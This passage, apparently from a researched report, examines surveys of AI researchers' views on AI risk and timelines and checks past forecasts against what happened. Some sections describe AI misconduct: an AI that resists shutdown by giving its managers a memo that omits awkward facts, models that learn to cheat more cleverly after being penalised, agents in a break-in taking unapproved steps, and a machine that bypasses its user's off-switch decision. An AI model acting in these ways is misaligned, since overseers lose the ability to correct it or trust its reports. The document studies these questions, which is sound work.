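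Researchers can also divide disagreement into differences between professions and differences within them. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists in the early surveys of its LEAP panel. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Most of the panel's disagreement therefore seems to be among people in the same profession. The panel expects human-level AI later than AI Impacts' respondents do, and this result makes it less likely that the panel's economists and policy researchers are the reason.

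### Which questions allow the split

Separating doubt from disagreement requires each respondent to show how unsure she is.

| What each respondent gives | Shows her own uncertainty? | Shows disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for several outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| A probability for one event, such as extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Three pairs of a year and a probability | Yes, with a fitted curve | Yes |
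| One best-guess year | No | Yes |
| One verdict, positive or negative | No | Only which way people lean |

A single probability is enough to describe someone's forecast of an event that either happens or doesn't, because a 10% chance that it happens implies a 90% chance that it doesn't. A verdict such as "positive" is much less informative. If everyone on a panel thought a good outcome 51% likely, they would all choose "positive", just as they would if they were certain of it. If they all thought it 50% likely and had to choose a side, about half might choose each, and the result would look like panel B. The 56% of experts who told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on the United States could therefore include many who barely lean that way.

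Asking several agree-or-disagree questions reveals a little more about what respondents think than asking one. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, found that 87% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, expected the field's future effect on the world to be good. They also found that 36% thought a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible, and about 23% held both views. The people in this last group evidently see more than one possible outcome, though calling a catastrophe "plausible" doesn't show how likely they think it is.

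AI Impacts' five-outcome question allows a full split, but someone has to choose a score for each outcome. The researcher in the earlier example gave probabilities of 25%, 40%, 15%, 13% and 7%, from extremely good to extremely bad. With scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, her mean is +0.63. If extinction seems ten times worse than a score of −2 implies, and the extremely bad outcome is scored −20 instead, her mean becomes −0.63 and her variance rises from 1.4 to 29. The new score makes her a pessimist instead of an optimist, although her probabilities are the same. Scoring outcomes only as good or bad avoids this choice, but it treats extinction as no worse than a mildly bad outcome.

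### How the pooling rule changes the headline

A survey team must also choose a pooling rule, a way to turn many answers into one. In the 2024 extinction results reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the middle answer was about 10%, and roughly a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. A simplified example has just three people, who answer 1%, 10% and 25%, with the 1% added to represent the skeptics.

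The three answers, 1%, 10% and 25%, have a mean of 12% and a median of 10%. Combining them with the geometric mean of odds gives 6.7%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so the answers become 1/99, 1/9 and 1/3. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives about 0.072, and dividing that by 1.072 turns it back into a probability. Using odds ensures that the group's probabilities of extinction and survival add up to 100%. The geometric means of the probabilities themselves are 6.3% for extinction and 87.4% for survival, which add up to less than 100%.

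The next table shows what happens when one of the three people changes her mind.

| Three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 25% | 12% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 25% | 11.7% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 0%, 10%, 25% | 11.7% | 10% | 0% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

Whether someone answers 1% or 0.1% hardly affects the mean, although the second probability of extinction is ten times smaller. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean of odds attractive in theory because it reflects such differences, but only if people mean their extreme answers literally. A single answer of 0% or 100% becomes the group's answer, whatever everyone else says, and if a survey contains both, the result is undefined. Many of AI Impacts' respondents gave 0% or 100% for dates, so Adamczewski could not use this method on the raw answers.

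One way around this is to replace extreme answers with milder ones before pooling, but the result then depends on the replacement chosen. If the 0% in the table becomes 1%, the group's answer is 6.7%. With 0.1% it is 3.2%, and with 0.01% it is 1.5%. Adamczewski regards the choice as too subjective for a headline result. He found, however, that the ordinary mean of the HLMI answers roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when answers below 10% are raised to 10% and those above 90% are lowered to 90%. That is a severe adjustment, since respondents were asked for the years in which they would give 10% and 90%.

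Another reason to avoid the geometric mean of odds for extinction is that it gives great weight to differences among very small probabilities. Answers this small changed the most, by a factor of nearly a million, when the organisers of the 2022 risk tournament altered the answer format. The arithmetic mean is easier to interpret, as the chance of extinction according to a respondent chosen at random. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use it. The median suits a reporter who wants to describe the typical researcher.

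The choice between median and mean matters in real data. In 2023, answers to the general extinction question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts generally uses medians for its headline extinction figures but means for its published HLMI dates. Both choices are reasonable, but a newspaper that prints a date and a risk from the same survey is reporting figures pooled in two different ways, probably without knowing it.

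For dates, the pooling rule also changes how confident the group appears. Adamczewski found that the median curve rises later than the mean curve at first and then overtakes it, so the median always gives a narrower range of dates. The mean curve is wider because its variance includes both people's own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other, so its width exaggerates how unsure individual researchers are. Taking the median probability for each year produces the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

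Readers can also mistake the margin of error for the range of opinion. Earlier charts of AI Impacts' dates showed that margin as a shaded 95% band around the mean curve. Adamczewski says a band containing 95% of respondents' own curves would cover almost the whole chart, so his charts show only the middle half. With tasks and occupations combined, the middle half of answers for full automation by 2103 runs from a 25% to a 100% chance.

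### Asking experts what other experts will say

In LEAP's scenario question, "rapid" progress meant that by the end of 2030 AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and complete years of research in days or weeks. "Slow" progress meant that AI would be a useful assistant but would rarely solve difficult scientific problems. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these shares as probabilities.

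A simple equation shows why that was wrong. Let *q* be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that she thinks will say so if it is, and *b* the share that she thinks will say so even if it isn't. Then

expected share = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

If she trusts the panel completely, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0, so an answer of 23% means she sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If she expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it has happened and 10% to report it when it hasn't, the same answer means a 16% chance. If those figures are 60% and 20%, it means a 7.5% chance. The institute collected only the expected share, so nobody can calculate *q* from the answers.

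The best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose a panelist accepts the 90% and 10% figures and gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If the institute penalises squared errors, as it did here, she should answer with the average, 28%. If it penalised absolute errors, she should answer 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people filling in a long survey will do this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said he had just given his own probability.

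The institute later corrected its wording, but that can't fix the data, because some people answered one question and some another, and nobody knows how many answered each.

The institute had good reasons for asking about the panel. As with its AGI question, it can score the forecasts against a vote of the panel. Ezra Karger of the institute also said that a stubborn panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still give useful information by predicting what his colleagues will say. That is a fair point, but governments want to know how likely rapid progress is. The critics proposed asking panelists for their own probability as well as a prediction about the panel, which would also show how much they trust one another.

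Election forecasters have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Asking people who will win, instead of how they will vote, has produced better forecasts of American presidential elections. PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations* reports that this question reduced errors in predicted vote shares by 51% compared with ordinary polls. But the share of people who expect a candidate to win isn't the share who will vote for her, so PollyVote converts one into the other with the equation *V* = 41.4 + 15.9 × *E*, where *E* is the fraction of people who expect the incumbent party to win and *V* is that party's predicted percentage of the vote. If 70% of people expect it to win, the forecast is about 52.5%.

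The political scientist Andreas Graefe estimated the original equation from 217 surveys taken before elections with known results. LEAP has no such past cases to show how the panel's expected votes relate to the speed of progress. Readers can't be expected to make the conversion themselves either. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) found that voters judge the closeness of an election differently when they see a candidate's probability of winning instead of her expected vote share.

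Questions about measurable results can be settled without the panel's opinion. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this. The median expert thought there was a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. Such a question covers only one kind of work, but panelists who answer it differently disagree about AI rather than about how their colleagues will vote.

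### What researchers believe about their colleagues

Surveys can also test how well experts know their own field by asking them to predict each other's answers. Michael and colleagues built their 2022 survey around this idea. Respondents said whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each statement. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side. They then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The main results come from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of all the researchers who had done so.

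| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough for practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
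| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

Scaling up means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Respondents thought nearly half their colleagues believed this would be enough, when about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models at the time did not reflect what most of the field thought. But respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, how many colleagues thought the field was good for the world.

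Some of these gaps would appear even if respondents were simply uninformed about their colleagues' opinions, not misled about them. People who pick a range at random will guess 50% on average, which is too high for unpopular opinions and too low for popular ones. Their average will also be accurate when opinion is evenly split, so the close match on whether models could understand language is weak evidence that respondents knew what their colleagues thought. But ignorance can't explain all of the gaps, because only 11% of respondents correctly guessed that more than 80% of colleagues wanted to draw more on neighbouring sciences, and random guessing would have produced about 20%.

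The sample is another possible explanation. Respondents were guessing what all active NLP researchers thought, but Michael and colleagues could compare the guesses only with the answers of those who took part. Of these, 73% worked in universities and 58% were in the United States, which has 35% of the members of the field's main association. On the question about neighbouring sciences, 85% of university researchers agreed, compared with 68% of those in industry. The industry figure is still well above the average guess of 53%, so including more industry researchers would have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

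More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. The few who were completely confident were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. If LEAP's panelists judge one another no better than this, their predictions about the panel are typically off by nearly as much as the 23% they gave for "rapid".

Claims by AI researchers such as Anna Wang and Jacob Coxon about opinion at their own companies have the same weakness. Both had worked closely with the people they described, but so had many of the NLP researchers who thought belief in scaling was almost three times as common as it was. An anonymous survey of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would be much better evidence.

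## What worried and unworried researchers know

Researchers who misjudge their colleagues' opinions may also not know the arguments behind them. Someone who calls the danger from AI overblown may have studied the case for it and found a flaw, or may never have read it. We can't distinguish the two from a survey that records only probabilities. Severin Field used a questionnaire and Vael Gates used long interviews to try to find out what unworried researchers know.

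### A questionnaire on safety concepts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning for at least a year or had published a peer-reviewed paper, and about 10% replied. Most of those emailed were NeurIPS authors. The others included around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

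Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead a capable system to the same intermediate steps. For example, staying switched on and getting more money and computing power would help an AI agent whether its task was to book flights or cure a disease. Many arguments that AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it depend on this idea.

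The survey's detailed results show that 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract gives the impression that only 21% had heard of it at all. The share who had at most heard of a concept was 33% for the alignment problem itself, 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

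Researchers can accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. So at least 30% of respondents accepted something like the idea without knowing its name well. Experts can also be unfamiliar with technical terms from their own field. About 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook account of how a model learns by reducing its errors on training data.

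Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average for six of them.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
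| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that it will have no goals of its own, someone can always switch it off, and the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself, and they want researchers to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

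These are clusters of beliefs, and many respondents don't fit neatly into either. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned and 43% said the risks are overstated, at least 20% must have said both. On average, safety researchers and academics gave similar answers about whether self-preservation will emerge, but very different ones about whether people could still turn the system off.

### How strong the link is

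In the survey's most quoted finding, the people least familiar with safety concepts worried least. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.05 to −0.4.

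A few respondents may account for most of this correlation. Field's occupation percentages match a group of 86, with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship where people study these concepts, and they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference among the other respondents, the whole sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2. Field could settle this by recalculating the correlation without them.

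Another of Field's comparisons probably passes that test, but narrowly. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The familiar group had perhaps 20 to 26 members. None of the eight safety researchers can have agreed, because their average on this statement is too low. If all eight belonged to the familiar group, removing them would raise that group's agreement from 15% to about a quarter. That is still below 41%, but it is based on only three or four people who agreed.

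But Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, especially its harder topics. An unworried researcher could reasonably ask whether they understand the systems that worry them.

### What researchers said when they heard the arguments

In February and March 2022, Gates put the arguments to 97 researchers in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

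Gates asked each person to imagine an AI running a company, then made two arguments. The first was that the AI would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, because nobody knows how to write human values down as a mathematical goal. The second was that it would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For example, if it needed human approval for its plans, it could send its managers a one-page memo that left out the awkward facts. Of those who responded to each argument, 55 of 95 accepted the first at some point in the conversation and 55 of 91 accepted the second.

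Those who rejected the first argument often said developers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or would catch failures in testing before release. Some said alignment needn't be perfect, since humans are badly aligned with one another too. Those who rejected the second argument mostly said designers would not give the system a goal that rewarded such behaviour, or that humans and other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees thought misuse by people was the bigger problem, and eleven thought other global risks were worse.

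These objections are about engineering, and a person can raise them without having read anything on AI safety. Most of them predict that developers will notice the problem and fix it. Whether that prediction is informed depends on whether the researcher knows what happened when people tried to fix such problems, and in 2022 there was less to know. Since then, some models have learned to cheat more cleverly when developers penalised cheating, as Christiano describes, which weakens the argument that testing will catch failures.

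Some people changed their minds. Nine of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen also gave an estimate of when it might. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask those who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so that percentage is too high for the whole group. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it.

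Interviewees who reported a lasting effect did not necessarily become more worried. Such reports were less common among interviewees who had accepted the first argument, so the interviews may have interested skeptics without persuading them. The counts of objections are rough, because one person sorted most of the answers into categories and nobody repeated the work independently.

### Why knowledge and worry might go together

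*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) found the same link as Field. Interviewees who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were more likely to accept the arguments, a relationship Gates called weak but fairly robust. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* also found the link in AI Impacts' 2022 data, where researchers who had thought more about high-level machine intelligence were more concerned about it. So the link is probably real, even if Field's sample exaggerates it. It could arise in at least three ways.

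Field's preferred explanation is that researchers dismiss the risk because they don't know the arguments for it. If so, teaching people the arguments should make them worry more. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and each had read for under five minutes, so the test would have missed an effect that takes hours of study to appear.

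Gates's interviews, which were longer, provide evidence both for and against Field's explanation. When Gates explained the argument to interviewees who had never heard of alignment, about half accepted it and the other half rejected it. Those who accepted it may well have been unconcerned earlier because they didn't know the argument.

Alternatively, worried people may seek out the literature. AI Impacts' 2023 results give some support to a version of this. Grace and colleagues report that people who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little, but they also gave extremely good outcomes a higher median, 15% against 10%. Reading about danger would not obviously make people more hopeful. A simpler explanation is that people who expect AI to change the world greatly, for better or worse,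 spend more time thinking about it.

The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) has the same ambiguity. About 40% of the undergraduates surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. The class may have taught them something alarming, or students who already thought AI was important may have chosen to take it. Either way, the result doesn't fit well with the claim that a technical education dispels this fear.

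The remaining explanation is that some researchers judged the premises weak and stopped reading, so they would score low on a vocabulary test because of their skepticism. I would expect them to know a little about the safety terms and to worry less than people who had never heard of the terms. Field found that people who had never heard of the terms were notably less concerned, which fits ignorance better as an explanation. But well-informed skeptics may be missing from the sample. Thomas Dietterich declined to take the AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American. If skeptics who know the arguments refuse such surveys more often than skeptics who don't, the results will make skeptics as a group look less informed than they are.

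A better study would record researchers' opinions first, randomly assign some of them several hours of reading on AI safety, and survey everyone again six months later.

| Explanation | Researchers assigned the literature | Researchers left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance causes dismissal | Become more worried and stay so | Worry more after they happen to read about it |
| Worried people seek it out | Hardly change | Worry first and read afterwards |
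| Skeptics rejected the premises | Hardly change, and can name the premise they reject | Read a little, then stop |

All three may be true of different people, in which case the study would show how common each is. The study should also assign the best skeptical writing to worried researchers, because a rise in worry after one-sided reading would show that the literature is persuasive, not that it is correct. It would need to check that each side can state the other's argument, which is harder than recognising its terms.

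### The informed skeptic's case

A skeptic who understands instrumental convergence can accept the logic but deny that it applies to the systems people will build. The argument is about a system that works toward an outcome over a long period, no matter how that outcome comes about. A language model that answers a question and stops has no long-term goal that staying switched on would serve. One of Field's respondents similarly argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate properties and that current language models have no motives of their own. On this view, a system could become far better than people at science and still be a tool.

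The skeptic can add that even a system with goals need not resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that Field cites, analyses a machine whose only aim is to benefit its user but which isn't sure what would do so. Suppose it is considering a step that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the user. Taking the step is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the user decide, and the user allows the step only when it is good, the average is half of 10, or 5. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the step, then

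average of max(*U*, 0) ≥ max(average of *U*, 0).

The left side is the value of letting the user decide, and the right side is the highest value the machine can get by deciding alone. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working.

Language models also make it less plausible that a machine would follow an instruction literally because it had no idea what people meant, as earlier writers feared. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may be much better able to interpret human goals. A skeptic can then argue, as Gates's interviewees did, that companies will test their systems and customers will reject the ones that misbehave. The skeptic can also expect early failures to be small enough to learn from.

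This is a serious case, and someone who knows the safety literature could make it. Its weakest part is the claim about tools. Companies now build agents that carry out long tasks, because customers want them. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in had a limited task and still took steps nobody had approved. But by Christiano's account, they never came to see people as obstacles, so the incident doesn't confirm the strongest form of instrumental convergence.

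The off-switch result also depends on conditions that may not hold. If the machine becomes certain of *U*, it gains nothing by asking. If the user makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 6, or 1.8, which is less than the 2 the machine gets by acting without asking. The machine must also have the user's benefit as its aim, whereas current training rewards high scores. A machine could understand what people want without aiming at it, as a successful fraudster does. The skeptic has to argue that training will produce the right aim as well as the understanding, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it will.

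### How the groups compare

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who lead work on AI safety and similar risks, surveyed people who planned to attend. Fifty-nine allowed their answers to be published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The table compares their answers with those of other groups.

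| Group | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 10% |
| Academics and industry researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5% in each group |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | Median 62% |
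| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same event | Median 70% |
| American voters, 2023 | Whether reducing AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 70% agreed |

The safety leaders know the arguments better than almost anyone, but their high estimates don't show that knowledge raises worry, because people who were already worried may be more likely to go into safety work. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 26% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25% chance. If those researchers were three times as likely as their colleagues to go into safety work, they would make up just over half of the people in it, and the median estimate there would be at least 25%, even if nobody had changed their mind after joining. Part of the leaders' 25% estimate may also reflect risks unrelated to AI, because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent attributed most of the extinction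 risk to the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

Academics and company researchers seem to differ very little. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* concluded from the 2022 data that academics were more concerned about existential risk and industry researchers more concerned about losing control of AI. Gates concluded from charts in the same analysis that industry researchers were more worried about both. A year later, the two groups' medians were equal. These results don't describe staff at the few leading companies, because "industry" includes anyone who does AI research for a business. Economists' views are even harder to isolate, though the early LEAP surveys found few differences between professions.

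The LEAP figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* are high because the threshold is low enough that a single software failure could meet it by costing $100 billion. The institute's question about AI killing at least 10% of humanity requires more than ten million times as many deaths, so we can infer almost nothing about that risk from the 62% and 70% figures. They still show that superforecasters are not always less worried than experts about harm from AI.

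Gates found that researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. The correlation with university rank had a magnitude of 0.37 among 67 people, stronger than the one Field found for familiarity. This is some evidence against the idea that only marginal figures take the risk seriously. But the analysis compared hundreds of pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few correlations would look strong by chance.

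### Small polls from 2026

The poll at the public Harvard event in March 2026 shows how little a self-selected sample can reveal about expert opinion. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, was the speaker. Around 180 people came, and 89 of them answered questions both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, reports the results.

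Before Soares spoke, 93% of these people already agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 YouGov poll that used the same wording. They had chosen to spend an evening on such a book, so they weren't a random sample. A random sample of 89 would have a tolerable margin of error of about ten percentage points, but recruiting a thousand people in the same way as these 89 would make the estimate more precise without removing the selection bias.

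Changes of opinion within the audience are a little more informative. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability after the talk and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Hearing the argument may have worried the newcomers, but they may also have felt social pressure, because they answered the same questions again just after listening to a persuasive speaker. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week. Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with the audience's estimates, so even this group doesn't clearly show that less informed people worry less.

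The safety leaders' survey has a similar problem. One critic complained that the organisers invited people partly for their views, gave them essays by prominent members of the same community, and then reported what they agreed on. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that attendees disagreed widely. This doesn't address how people were chosen. The survey is useful as a record of what this community thinks, but its 59 respondents are not a representative sample of AI experts.

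### Interests on both sides

Employees with shares in an AI company have a financial reason to dismiss dangers that might lead to regulation. If that motive were strong, industry researchers should give lower risk estimates than academics, but in 2023 the two groups' medians were the same. In Field's survey the industry group was slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but with 14 people the difference could easily be chance. These comparisons can't rule out a bias among the few people with very large shareholdings, who may also be the ones governments listen to most.

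Careers probably matter more for most researchers. Someone who has spent ten years on computer vision would have to start again to work on alignment. Gates's interviewees who weren't interested in alignment research often said they had other priorities and skills, and those who were interested wanted problems close to their existing work. Such people have an incentive to believe that the problem is unimportant or that someone else is handling it. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because their grants and jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously.

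Ideology can affect which questions people ask and which results they stress, even when they report the answers honestly. A fellowship for safety researchers funded Field, and Gates wanted to know whom to recruit into alignment research. Field tested knowledge of safety and of machine learning with four terms each, but the paper's conclusion mentions only the gap in safety knowledge. On the other side, the team behind the University College London survey works on responsible innovation. Responsible AI UK presented the survey under the headline "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not", although the team had asked researchers only what worried them most. A skeptic and a safety researcher could reduce this problem by designing a survey together and agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean.

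## Past predictions about AI compared with what happened

Once the date in a forecast has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened, so the forecaster's motives and reading matter much less. AI researchers have made dated forecasts since the 1950s. Most of the famous early dates have passed, as have some of the dates researchers gave AI Impacts in 2016.

### The founders' forecasts

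Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." His deadline of 1985 was at least four decades too early. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

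In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is the boldest forecast attributed to him, but he later denied having said it. His 1967 book is more reliable evidence. In it he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That was also too optimistic, though "a generation" and "substantially" are imprecise.

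In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy examined how typical such statements were. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts exaggerate it by repeating the most extreme quotations. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about narrow programs that businesses could use.

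An early poll supports him. In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Few expected it within ten years, and most chose twenty years, fifty years or longer. Fifty years meant 2022, which now looks early but not absurd. Simon helped found the field and was badly wrong about it, but his failure isn't evidence that AI researchers as a group have always promised human-level machines in twenty years.

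Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions contains 257 statements about AI, of which 95 give a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fall 15 to 25 years after the statement. But the collection includes only predictions that people published and others later found, so it over-represents people with something striking to say. Since Grace found a spreadsheet mistake, it also no longer supports the claim that experts predict no differently from anyone else. It doesn't show that experts predict better, either, because human-level AI had not arrived by any of the predicted dates that have passed, whether they came from experts or laypeople.

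Survey forecasts given as probabilities are harder to refute. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2022. The 10% dates for the survey's four expert groups fell between 2020 and 2024, and all have now passed. The fact that HLMI did not arrive by then is only weak evidence against these forecasts. A more cautious forecaster who gave HLMI a 1% chance would have assigned a 99% probability to what happened, compared with the respondents' 90%, so the outcome favours that forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

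### Dates for particular tasks

Forecasts about narrower achievements can be checked sooner. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues pointed out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that the answers would eventually show how reliable the experts were. As a group, the researchers expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. Later rounds of the survey repeated all 32 questions, and the 2023 round added seven more.

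The table covers seven tasks. Of the two columns of dates from 2016, one gives the median answers of people who named a year, which Alexander used, and the other gives the combined forecast of everyone who answered. The 2022 dates also come from Alexander. For 2023, Grace and colleagues gave a figure for the wait for publishable theorems, and "by" marks a year by which respondents as a group thought there was at least a 50% chance that the task would be achieved.

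| Task | 2016, people who named a year | 2016, everyone | 2022 | 2023 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Build a website that takes payments | – | – | – | By 2028 | Probably 2025 |
| Fine-tune a language model | – | – | – | By 2028 | Probably 2025 |
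| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Disputed |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | No clear case |

The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself, after the competition, and gave the model a lot of computing power. Even so, the result came about nine years after the 2016 survey, whose respondents had expected it to take about 34. The 2022 respondents were much closer, predicting 2027.

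To meet the survey's standard for proving theorems, a system must prove publishable results "routinely and autonomously" and come up with the statements as well as the proofs. AI systems have now proved new results. Whether they meet the standard depends on who chose the problems, how much people helped, and what top journals would accept. But the dates given in 2016 were much too late unless it takes another three decades for a system to meet it.

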